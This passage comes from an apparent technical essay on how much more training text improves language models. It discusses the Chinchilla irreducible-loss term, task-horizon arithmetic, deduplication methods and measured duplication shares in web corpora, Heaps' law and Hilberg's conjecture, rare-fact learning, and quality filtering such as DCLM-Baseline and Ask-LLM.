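E is an unreliable measure of the unpredictability that remains in text when a reader knows everything relevant. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", which encouraged some people to compare a model's loss with E and conclude that the model has learned nearly everything text can teach. But E rose by 0.12 nats in the refit, more than the entire text penalty at 15 trillion tokens. With the rounded published constants, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.82, which is the refit's value for E and therefore the lowest loss its formula allows for any model.

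The choice of equation matters as much as the fitting. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two equations to the losses of models trained on computer programs. The Chinchilla equation gave a substantial irreducible loss, while the other gave one close to zero.

The loss may have no fixed floor. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured how well four models predicted the next piece of text as they saw more of the preceding text. On web pages, the predictions were still improving after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. On poems, they seemed to level off. A reader of a long document learns its subject, its vocabulary and its author's habits, so how unpredictable the next word is depends on how much the reader has seen. E describes one kind of corpus, split into tokens in one way and read in stretches of limited length.

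More careful work treats the floor as an assumption. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte, then repeats its analysis with 0.638, the lowest loss that any released model had reached under the same conditions (Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base). Using the second value assumes that no model can reach a lower loss than that one. Published data don't rule out either value.

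### Why a small drop in loss can matter

A gain of 0.007 nats could matter to users, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy. Any decent model predicts "America" after "the United States of", and more text cannot improve much on that. Doubling the probability of the right token at one place in a hundred, with nothing else changed, would lower the average loss by about 0.007 nats. A user would notice if those places were the steps of a calculation or the name of a rare disease, but not if the gain were spread thinly over punctuation and common phrases. The Chinchilla formula predicts only the average loss, so it cannot be used to distinguish these cases.

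Small improvements can also add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length of task that a model completes with a chosen success rate *s*:

H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.5 percent, it can complete one of 138 steps equally often. A test of single steps would show a gain of half a percentage point, even though the length of task the model can complete has doubled.

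The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a deliberately dull task, looking up numbers in a given list and keeping a running total. Almost every model got the first step right. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without reasoning first, was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns. The models also made more mistakes once they had made some, so the assumption of a constant error rate fails. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, completed over 2,100 steps.

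These results give good reason to distrust short tests that appear to level off. They are weaker evidence for the value of more text, because Sinha and colleagues compared models of different sizes and ways of answering, and the longest runs came from reasoning. We also can't infer the accuracy of a step directly from the loss. To conclude that another 15 trillion tokens would let a model complete longer tasks, someone would have to show that the extra text makes its individual steps more reliable.

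### Whether task scores follow the loss

In the most favourable studies, loss closely tracks task performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with several ways of stretching limited text, and found that a single curve related loss to task performance for all of them. However, the models were too small to beat chance on the mathematics, coding and trivia tests, so the researchers instead measured how well the models predicted the correct answer, which is itself a loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds it mixed, but cites work by Mayilvahanan and others in which models with equal loss had equal abilities, even when they differed in size and design, as long as they had the same training data.

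That condition is a problem for anyone judging the value of new text, because new text changes the training data. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, for example, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. Which corpus appeared to give better answers for the same loss depended on whether they measured the loss on web pages or on computer code.

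Even with the data held constant, scores on most tasks did not improve smoothly as the loss fell. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or did not change. Results also depended on the experimental setting. Scores on a test of common sense improved steadily in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's. One task seemed to show no trend only because the models' losses were too similar to reveal it. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may make more tasks predictable.

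Researchers at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and fitted accuracy directly to the computing budget, without using the loss as an intermediate step:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

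C is the training computation in FLOP, and each of 12 popular tests has its own A and α. On runs with up to 6.7 times more computation than any run used in the fit, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 on school mathematics. Predicting the loss first and then the score was less accurate because the errors of the two steps compounded.

The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe, well-established tests and a modest extrapolation, and they excluded from the fit any run that scored within 5 points of random guessing, where sudden jumps would begin. Lourie and colleagues looked at a much broader and messier set of tasks. Developers who keep their recipe fixed can therefore forecast scores on familiar tests fairly well, but nobody can predict from a 0.007-nat fall in loss alone how contract translation will change.

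Averages over many tasks are safer to rely on than scores on single tasks. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that single-task scores varied considerably between saved copies of the same model, especially when the model was small. It also reports that scores based on probabilities gave smoother trends than counts of correct answers. A one-point change on one benchmark after a corpus grows may therefore be noise.

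Pretraining loss predicts task performance even less reliably after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) trained models that differed only in their setting for weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and then fine-tuned them for reasoning tasks. The models with the lowest pretraining loss usually did better afterwards, but in three of the five groups, a model with a lower loss sometimes did worse than one with a higher loss.

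### When more text makes a model harder to adapt

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where more training text hurt, which never happens in the Chinchilla formula. The researchers took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its training, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3 percent on a test of instruction following and about 2 percent on several standard benchmarks. Its performance had dropped to the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion. The harm appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens.

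Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B had kept improving on every test as it trained on more text. But the extra text also made it more fragile, so the same change to its parameters destroyed more of what it had learned. Springer and colleagues demonstrated this in much smaller models by adding random noise to the parameters, which damaged predictions more the longer a model had trained. The saved copies of OLMo-1B came from a single run in which the training steps gradually shrank, so this could have caused the fragility instead of the extra text. The experiments with smaller models ruled that out.

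Harm of this kind is mainly a concern for small models trained on a great deal of text. It appeared in OLMo-1B after more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, whereas training a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens uses 38 per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) extrapolates from smaller experiments to estimate when a related problem, a declining ability to learn new tasks, begins. It puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. By that estimate, the problem would already have begun in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. But the estimate extrapolates far beyond the models it is based on, a weakness it shares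 with the Chinchilla extrapolations.

Evidence from larger released models is thin. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports on four open models that researchers trained further on newer text. On material from after the models' original cutoff dates, a model with about 555 tokens per parameter gained 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, one with 2,000 gained 0.07 and one with 2,740 gained 0.05, so the gain shrank as the ratio rose. The fourth, a Llama model with 1,870, does not fit this pattern because it gained only 0.02.

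Developers may be able to avoid the problem by changing how they train. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a training method that steers a model towards parameters that tolerate small changes. In tests on models with 60 million parameters, trained on up to 192 billion tokens, the method made them less sensitive to fine-tuning. Developers of small, cheap models have the most reason to care whether it also works for models the size of OLMo-1B, because they train on far more text than is compute-optimal.

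## Measuring how much of a new batch repeats the old

The estimate of about 0.01 nats for another 15 trillion tokens assumes that the new text is of the same kind as the old but does not repeat it. Real batches do repeat it, because crawlers fetch the same pages month after month, websites copy each other's articles, and many people explain the same things in their own words. A defender of the small-returns claim can therefore argue that the next 15 trillion tokens contain much less than 15 trillion tokens of new material. Researchers can check this before training by comparing the new batch with the old one.

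### How to find three kinds of repetition

The simplest kind of repetition is an exact copy. To find exact copies, a program passes each document through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a number of fixed length. Identical documents get the same number, and changing a single comma gives an unrelated number, so the program keeps only the first document with each number. This takes little enough computation to run on a whole web archive, but it misses two copies of a news story with different dates at the top.

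Near-copies like these are harder to find, because 10 billion documents form 50 billion billion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. The usual method is MinHash. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe the version they used on FineWeb, a large open corpus made from Common Crawl:

1. The program cuts each document into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity of two documents, called their Jaccard index, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. Two 100-word pages that differ in one word near the middle have 96 sequences each and share 91, so their index is 91/101, or 0.90.
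2. The program hashes every sequence and keeps the smallest number. In the example, each of the 101 sequences is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the two pages agree if it comes from one of the 91 they share. The chance of agreement therefore equals the Jaccard index.
3. The program does this with 112 different hash functions, so 112 numbers now stand for each document.
4. It divides the 112 numbers into 14 groups of 8, and treats two documents as near-copies if all 8 numbers agree in at least one group. Documents linked through a common match form a cluster, and the program keeps one of them at random.

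For two documents with a Jaccard index of *s*, the chance of a match is:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

*RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026), a study of German university websites, reports that with these settings the program catches 92 percent of pairs with an index of 0.8, 56 percent at 0.7 and 5 percent at 0.5. It therefore misses some near-copies and flags some pairs that are less similar than intended. When Idahl and colleagues checked samples of the flagged pairs, 19 to 67 percent had an index of at least 0.8, depending on which collections they were comparing.

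Two otherwise different pages can also share a long passage, such as a legal notice. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found such passages by joining all documents into one string and sorting every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows. Repeated passages end up next to each other in the sorted list, so a single scan finds every repeated passage of 50 tokens or more.

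The third kind of repetition is the same content in different words, which none of these methods can detect. Researchers look for it with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program compares the lists and flags documents whose similarity exceeds a threshold, typically around 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical.

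Comparing documents by their embeddings often mistakes different documents for duplicates. For *CuraWeb*, a corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge pairs at different levels of similarity. GPT-4o judged that 37.5 percent of the pairs scoring 0.99 or more were not duplicates, as were 85 percent of those scoring between 0.90 and 0.92. Technical documents are especially likely to be wrongly matched, because different papers in one field share a lot of vocabulary. Li and colleagues therefore had their program delete a document only when several matches indicated that it was a duplicate, which cut the error rate for scores of 0.99 or more to 28 percent.

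### How much of the web is repetition

Li and colleagues applied all three methods to twelve years of Common Crawl. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on the open model of that name, describes a similar process that uses repeated passages instead of embeddings in the last step. Idahl and colleagues looked for exact copies in 26 crawls of German university websites. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports on near-copies in an Armenian corpus and in a Russian one that the same crawler gathered.

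| Collection | Kind of repetition | Share removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, 2013–2024 (CuraWeb) | Exact copies | 78% of documents |
| | Near-copies, after filtering | 66% of documents |
| | Close embeddings | 19% of documents |
| Common Crawl to the end of 2024, after filtering (Olmo 3) | Exact copies | 67% of documents |
| | Near-copies | 23% of documents |
| | Repeated passages | 14% of the text |
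| German university web pages, 2012–2025 | Exact copies | 86% of documents |
| Armenian corpus | Near-copies | 22.4% of documents |
| Russian corpus from the same crawler | Near-copies | 0.9% of documents |
| English Wikipedia (Lee and colleagues) | Near-copies | 0.4% of documents |

Each percentage is a share of what remained after the previous step. In the Olmo 3 corpus, the three steps together reduced 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Its developers searched for near-copies separately in each of 32 parts of the corpus, which may be one reason they found a smaller share than Li and colleagues did.

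Most of a raw crawl is evidently repetition, but the share depends heavily on the source. *From Zero to Hero* attributes the high share of repetition in Armenian to the country's news sites, since the same process removed almost nothing from the Russian corpus. A percentage from one collection therefore does not carry over to new text from another source.

These percentages are also weaker evidence about returns than they seem, because developers usually count a corpus after removing duplicates. If three-quarters of a crawl is copies, they must collect about four times as many documents to get the same number of unique ones, but each unique document can still be worth as much as before. Duplication therefore mainly reduces the supply of new text. Only repetition that remains after deduplication could support the claim that adding data brings small returns.

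A better measure of a new batch is the share of it that no earlier batch contained. Idahl and colleagues calculated this for the German university sites. In February 2013, 92.4 percent of the tokens on web pages were new to the archive. By June 2025 the share had fallen to 40.5 percent, which was still 3.4 billion new tokens. Among PDF files, which stay online longer, the new share fell from 49.4 percent to 8.3 percent. Some of the text counted as new was already online, because a single crawl reaches about half of the sites' pages and can find old pages that earlier crawls missed.

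New sources seem to add much more new text than new crawls of old sources. Idahl and colleagues searched for their German documents in three existing German corpora and found no likely match for 88 percent of them. Their collection also contained 87.6 billion tokens of German academic research, compared with 64.9 billion in two large web corpora with five times as much German text overall. This shows that a specialised crawl can find a lot of text that a general one misses, although the exact difference depends on how strictly a program decides that a document is German. The researchers did not train a model on the collection, so the value of this text is unknown.

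### What happened to models trained on the rest

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the web corpus C4, with and without its duplicates. C4's makers had already removed many repeated paragraphs, yet one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations still occurred more than 60,000 times. When the model trained on the original C4 generated text without a prompt, over 1 percent of its tokens belonged to long passages copied from the corpus. Removing either near-copies of documents or repeated passages cut this share roughly tenfold. The models trained on these smaller versions of C4 predicted unseen documents as well or better, except documents with near-copies in the original training set.

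About 4.6 percent of C4's test documents had a near-copy among its training documents, so a model could achieve a low loss on them by memorizing the copies. Loss is therefore a reliable measure of a new batch's value only if the batch contains no copies of the test documents.

Later corpora gave similar results. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that a less thorough version of MinHash removed fewer documents and produced worse models. When Li and colleagues left out the embedding step, their 3-billion-parameter models scored lower throughout training. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb, compared models trained on 350 billion tokens before and after deduplication. Models improved in most languages, but by very different amounts, with no clear relation to how much text the language had.

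A modest number of leftover duplicates can waste a substantial share of the computation used in training. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained small models on text in which 90 percent of the tokens were new and 10 percent came from repeated documents. Repeating many documents a few times did less harm than repeating a moderate number of documents a moderate number of times. The worst case for a model with 344 million parameters was about 100 to 150 repeats, when it did only as well as a model trained on clean text with two-thirds of the computation. The repeats raised the loss by just a few percent, but loss falls so slowly with computation that making up even a small rise takes a lot more of it. The two-thirds figure is approximate because it relies on a curve fitted to only six runs.

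### When removing more duplicates did not help

Penedo and colleagues expected that thoroughly removing near-copies would give the best corpus. They began with 36 trillion tokens from 96 crawls and worked backwards from the newest, deleting any document that matched one in a later crawl, which left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on a sample of these were hardly better than models trained on text with all its duplicates left in.

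To find out why, they looked at a crawl from 2013, of which the process had kept about a tenth. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens it had kept and another on text it had deleted, after removing the duplicates within that text. The model trained on the deleted text did better. In the samples they read, the kept text had more advertising, more meaningless lists of keywords and worse formatting.

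This happens because the process keeps only the newest copy of each page. A useful page that stays online for ten years appears in many crawls, so the process deletes it from all the older ones. A spam page that was online for a month in 2013 has no later copy, so it survives. The oldest crawls are therefore left with pages that did not stay online. Olmo 3 likewise treats the number of copies as a weak sign of quality.

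Penedo and colleagues then removed near-copies only within each crawl. This left 20 trillion tokens, five times as many, and gave clearly better models. They suspect that most of the benefit of removing near-copies comes from deleting clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that deleting copies of a page found in fewer than about a hundred places can do harm. Part of the improvement may come from training on good pages several times.

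The same web therefore contained 4 trillion tokens by one rule and 20 trillion by another, and the larger corpus was better even though it had more repetition. Forecasters who quote a figure for how much unique text remains should say which rule produced it. The experiment also shows that new text can be nearly worthless, so a batch with a high share of it is not necessarily valuable.

### A clinical corpus that was 79 percent redundant

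In *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) found much more repetition in a different kind of corpus. It contained 2.51 billion tokens of diagnoses, events, and questions with answers, which a language model had extracted from 167,034 published descriptions of patients. Lazem and Teahan traced where each token came from and classed 79.4 percent as redundant, 10.9 percent as unique content, and 9.7 percent as labels and identifiers.

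The researchers then tested whether the redundancy affected training. They further trained a medical language model with 150 million parameters on 174 million words, taken either from the full corpus or from a version with the repetition removed. Both runs used the same amount of text, so any difference in results had to come from what the text contained. They measured how well each resulting model found disease names in scientific abstracts, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed names and false alarms. Removing the repetition raised the score from 0.672 to 0.701 on one benchmark and from 0.603 to 0.617 on another.

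The result is good evidence that a model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one, and that raw size describes a corpus poorly. But the 79 percent figure cannot be applied to the web. About 67 percentage points of it came from software that pasted passages of the original description next to each extracted item, so a patient's story appeared 43 times on average. Removing only these pasted passages gave most of the gain on the first benchmark and nearly all of it on the second. The part of the corpus with one summary per patient had almost no repetition. Lazem and Teahan had expected deduplication to help most with rare diseases but found no reliable effect.

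### Repetition that only a strong model notices

Deduplication leaves behind text that repeats the same content in different words, which is harder to remove. A model may learn little from a well-written page if it has already read the same content elsewhere. Sumner's hundred textbooks repeat each other this way, and such repetition could lower the value of every new token.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, looked for repetition in about 190 million deduplicated educational web pages. They took random samples of increasing size and measured how similar each page's embedding was to that of its closest neighbour. This similarity should rise as the sample grows, because each page has more possible matches. It rose as predicted up to about a million pages, but above 10 million, close matches became much more common than the trend had suggested.

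They also compared the changes that a document and its translation would make to a model's parameters in training. In weak models, the two changes were no more alike than those from unrelated documents, and sometimes less, but in stronger models they were clearly more alike. The same corpus may therefore contain less variety for a strong model than for a weak one. This counts against Meta's finding that larger models gain more from the same additional text, although both can be true if the additional text is varied enough.

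How much this matters for training is still uncertain. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognise such similarities, so they tested exact repeats instead, which they call a worst case, in models with up to 344 million parameters. Limited variety hurt the larger of these models more. But two pages on photosynthesis with nearly identical embeddings are not exact repeats, because one may contain a figure, an example or an explanation that the other lacks.

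Pages built from a template show the problem clearly. Li and colleagues found clusters of hundreds of thousands of nearly identical pages, including tax tables for different jurisdictions and salary calculators for American states. A program that keeps only one of the tax tables removes much repeated wording, but it also removes the tax rates for every other jurisdiction.

### Why new text keeps bringing rare items

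New text would keep adding something even after a perfect filter for repetition, because people use words so unevenly. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. If the most common word in a million words of English occurs 60,000 times, the second most common should occur about 30,000 times, the hundredth 600 times and the 60,000th once. The law is only approximate, but in almost any corpus a large share of the different words, often around half, do occur only once.

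Behind the words that occur once are others that are a little rarer and happened not to occur at all. Suppose that a word turns up once in 10 million words on average. A corpus of 1 million words has a 90 percent chance of missing it, a corpus of 10 million has a 37 percent chance, and one of 100 million almost certainly contains it. By then, though, the corpus has started to include some of the words that occur once in a billion. Vocabulary therefore keeps growing, but more and more slowly, and Heaps' law describes this growth:

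V = K × n^b

V is the number of different words in a text of n words, and K and b are constants that depend on the language and the kind of text. For English, b is often around 0.5. With b = 0.5 and K = 40, the formula gives:

| Words read so far | Different words so far | Rate of new words at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 100 million | 400,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 10 billion | 4 million | 1 in 5,000 |
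| 1 trillion | 40 million | 1 in 50,000 |

Once a corpus reaches a trillion words, only one in every 50,000 words added is new to it, but the next trillion would still add more than 16 million new words. Both sides of the argument about existing text can therefore be describing the same curve correctly, one citing the low rate of new words as a sign of saturation and the other citing their large total.

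New words are not necessarily worth learning. No language has 40 million words in the ordinary sense, and most of the words that appear late would be misspellings, usernames and product codes. But the names of obscure diseases, villages and chemical compounds also appear late. Heaps' law shows that new words keep appearing, but not how many of them are needed.

The web's constant turnover also keeps up the supply. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, a study from the foundation that runs Common Crawl, found that the number of different web addresses it had collected between 2020 and 2025 kept growing, at a slowing rate. They explain the growth with a simple model. Between one crawl and the next, a share *a* of addresses survives and new ones replace the rest, and each crawl reaches a share *c* of those that exist. In the long run, the share of new addresses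 in each crawl settles at:

new share = (1 − a) / (1 − a × (1 − c))

If 90 percent of addresses survive from one crawl to the next and each crawl reaches half of them, the share of addresses in a crawl that are new settles at 0.1/0.55, or 18 percent. Paris and colleagues found that a single survival rate did not fit the data. They had to assume that some addresses are permanent and appear in every crawl, while others come and go. After the first crawl, all new addresses come from the short-lived group, which includes news as well as the kind of spam that FineWeb's deduplication left behind. These new addresses may also hold text that earlier crawls already collected.

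### Hilberg's conjecture

New words are a small part of what a text contains, but Hilberg's conjecture makes a similar claim about information in general. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text from up to 100 preceding letters. The engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results in 1990, and the uncertainty about the next letter seemed to fall in proportion to one over the square root of the number of letters already seen. If that continued forever, the total information in a text would grow with the square root of its length, so a text 100 times as long would contain 10 times as much information. Additional text would keep adding new information, but at an ever slower rate.

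Hilberg's original version also implies that the next letter eventually becomes almost perfectly predictable, which few people find plausible. A weaker version adds a constant amount of unpredictability per letter, for choices that no amount of earlier text helps to predict. In this version, the information in earlier text that helps to predict later text grows without limit.

The conjecture remains unproved, and mathematics alone cannot settle it, because it is about how people write. Shannon's experiment stopped at 100 letters, so Hilberg extrapolated from very short texts. In 2016 Ryosuke Takahira, Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii and Łukasz Dębowski compressed corpora of up to 7.8 gigabytes in six languages and extended the resulting curves. They concluded that some unpredictability always remains, which contradicts the original version of the conjecture. They also concluded that uncertainty falls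 towards this minimum in a similar way in all six languages, which partly supports the weaker version. A compression program can miss patterns, so it gives only an upper limit on the information in a text. The steady improvement that Scheibner and colleagues measured on web pages also fits the conjecture, but their results for poems do not.

The weaker version of Hilberg's conjecture has the same form as the text part of the Chinchilla formula, with a fixed floor and a penalty that shrinks as a power of the amount of text. This gives some support to the view that models keep learning from more text, but it isn't independent proof that they do so at 15 trillion tokens, because Hilberg was writing about a reader of one continuous text and a corpus consists of billions of separate ones.

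### Rare facts

Facts are distributed as unevenly as words. Millions of pages mention the capital of France, while a few may mention the founding date of a small-town newspaper. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues took two large sets of trivia questions and counted, for each question, the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. On one set, BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

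To test whether facts with many mentions are simply easier, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model on a corpus from which they had deleted the documents relevant to some of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell, so the documents themselves made a difference.

An increase of 30 points over three tenfold steps is about 10 points per step, or 3 points per doubling. If the same relation holds as a corpus grows, doubling the text would add about 3 points on facts like these. That gain is small, but it is much larger than you would expect from the fall of less than one percent in the loss.

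These results also show that an article can be redundant by the usual definition and still be useful, because a model trained on ten articles about a fact still gets it wrong most of the time. In controlled experiments from 2023 and 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. The models stored about twice as much knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training as when it appeared 100 times. Models trained on only one wording of each biography could often recite it but not answer questions about the person, while models trained on several wordings could answer them. Different wording of the same content, the third kind of redundancy, may be what a model needs to learn a rare fact.

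In the clinical study, the number of times a disease was mentioned in the additional training text mattered, but it did not determine the models' scores by itself. On the first benchmark, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.47 on diseases that never appeared in that text, and between 0.82 and 0.87 on diseases that did. On the second, they scored about 0.63 on absent diseases, slightly higher than on rare ones (0.59 to 0.60) but well below common ones (0.82 to 0.84). Finding a disease name in a sentence is easier than recalling a fact because the surrounding words give hints, and many of the absent diseases had appeared in the models' earlier medical training.

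### Facts later than the corpus, and the reply from search

A corpus of any size lacks facts that emerged after it was collected. The web pages in Olmo 3's corpus end on 31 December 2024, so a model can't learn from them who won the 2026 World Cup, however they are filtered or how often it rereads them. The same applies to new laws, prices, software versions and scientific results. Taken literally, the claim that existing text is enough is false for any task that depends on such facts.

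This is a need for recent text, though, rather than more text. Reports on a year's events add little text to a corpus of trillions of tokens, and people will keep writing them even if developers have used up everything older. Developers therefore have to keep collecting text to cover new facts, but that does little to show that a shortage of text will hold AI back.

The usual reply is that a model can look up such facts instead of learning them in training. A model with a search tool sends a query and reads the returned pages as part of its prompt before it answers. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving models relevant documents this way made their accuracy depend much less on how often the training corpus mentioned the fact. For a single question about an obscure or recent fact, search takes less compute than training and is easier to keep up to date.

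When Idahl and colleagues tried in August 2026 to download a sample of the web pages in their archive, they could get 75 percent of those from June 2025 but only 19 percent of those from February 2013. A search of the live web would therefore miss most of the 2013 pages unless an archive or another site had a copy, though a model trained on them may still retain their content.

A model also needs enough training on a subject to search for it well. It may not search for a disease that never appeared in its training text, just as a doctor who has never heard of the disease would not look it up. Search works best when the question names the missing information, and helps less when the answer depends on noticing a connection between two facts that nobody has mentioned. It also requires that somebody has written the page, so it replaces some training on new text but not the text itself.

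## Whether a small high-quality selection can replace the whole web

After removing duplicates, developers usually discard most of the remaining pages because they judge them to be of poor quality. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open corpus from 2024, keeps less than 2 percent of its original web text, and models trained on it do better on many tests than models trained on less strictly filtered text. In experiments, strict selection works better when computing power is limited, but its advantage shrinks as models grow and train for longer, so a shortage of ordinary web pages could still matter to developers.

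### From simple rules to a trained classifier

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built DCLM-Baseline from 240 trillion tokens, all the text in Common Crawl from before 2023. They first extracted the text from each page's code. Better extraction raised the average score on 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points.

They then applied simple rules. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) lists the usual kinds, which check a page's language, its statistics (such as sentence length and the share of symbols) and whether it contains certain keywords. One rule in DCLM-Baseline removes pages that repeat too many lines or phrases. Another requires a page to contain at least two very common English words, such as "the" or "with".

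After removing near-copies, Li and colleagues used a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort documents into two groups. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, reports that the good examples came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and from OpenHermes, a set of instructions with answers. The ordinary examples were web pages that had passed the rules. The classifier scored every page from 0 to 1, and they kept the highest-scoring pages, which came to 3.8 trillion tokens.

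In models with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens, accuracy on MMLU ranged from 35 to 44 percent depending on the classifier used to select the training text. The best classifier looked only at words and pairs of neighbouring words, and it beat methods that asked a language model to judge each page. It also takes far less compute to run, which is why *MiniCPM4* (2025) uses the same type. People's judgments of quality were of limited use for finding good training text.

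Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what an ideal classifier of this kind measures:

score = p(good) / (p(good) + p(web))

Here p(good) is the probability of finding such a page among the good examples, and p(web) is the probability of finding it on the ordinary web. A kind of page that makes up 2 percent of the good examples and 0.1 percent of the web scores 0.95. Another kind is more common among the good examples, at 5 percent, but scores only 0.5 because it is equally common on the web. The filter therefore selects pages unlike the ordinary web, which are not necessarily the pages most like the good examples.

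### The evidence for selection

Microsoft's phi models made the idea popular. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) introduced phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for writing computer programs. Its developers trained it for about eight passes over only 7 billion tokens of "textbook quality" text. Experiments with its successor, Phi-2, suggested that expert curation let a model outperform others up to 25 times its size. The phi models are weak evidence about selection, though, because GPT-3.5 generated part of phi-1's corpus and the developers kept some details of that process secret.

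Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, tested selection more directly with Ask-LLM, a method they had first presented in 2024. They asked a language model whether each document was well formatted and contained usable knowledge of the world, and scored the document by the probability of a "yes". They then trained T5-Large, which has 800 million parameters, on the best tenth of the web corpus C4. Every model they compared processed 524 billion tokens, so the model trained on the selection went through it about 28 times.

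| Training text | Unique tokens | SuperGLUE | MMLU | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 184 billion | 82.5 | 40.7 | 73.0 |
| Random tenth | 18 billion | 82.3 | 41.8 | 71.5 |
| Best tenth by Ask-LLM | 18 billion | 82.5 | 44.2 | 78.2 |

The model trained on a selected tenth of the text matched or beat full training on these tests. But a random tenth also came close to matching full training, so a model this small evidently gained little from most of C4. The gain from choosing well (the difference between the last two rows) is large for question answering and negligible for SuperGLUE. C4 is also already cleaned, so the experiment does not compare a selection with the raw web.

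Selecting text also takes computing time. In the researchers' example, scoring all of C4 took 10 hours of processor time for every 24 hours of training. The selected text shortened training by 44 percent, so scoring and training together took 23.4 hours, only slightly less than the original 24. Developers save more time when they reuse the scores for later models. The developers of Google's Gemma 3 models used a variant of Ask-LLM to reduce the amount of low-quality text in their corpus.

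DCLM-Baseline gave more impressive results with larger models. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, and it scored 64 percent on MMLU. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 66 percent but took 6.6 times as much computation to train.

However, the advantage shrank when the Apple researchers trained for longer. They trained models with and without DCLM-Baseline's classifier, using text from a pool of 24 trillion tokens that had already passed the rules. After 140 billion tokens of training, the classifier raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on ten tests from 56.0 to 61.0. After 1.4 trillion tokens, it raised the average only from 63.3 to 64.8. The gain on MMLU fell from 25 points to 8.5. By then, the model trained without the classifier was slightly ahead on four of the ten tests, including TriviaQA, a test of factual questions.

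### What filtering does to the scaling law

A filter can change any of the five constants in the Chinchilla formula. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured all five for 23 corpora made from Common Crawl. They had filtered 14 of these and used a language model to rewrite text for the other nine. In total they trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. These are their results for five of the filtered corpora:

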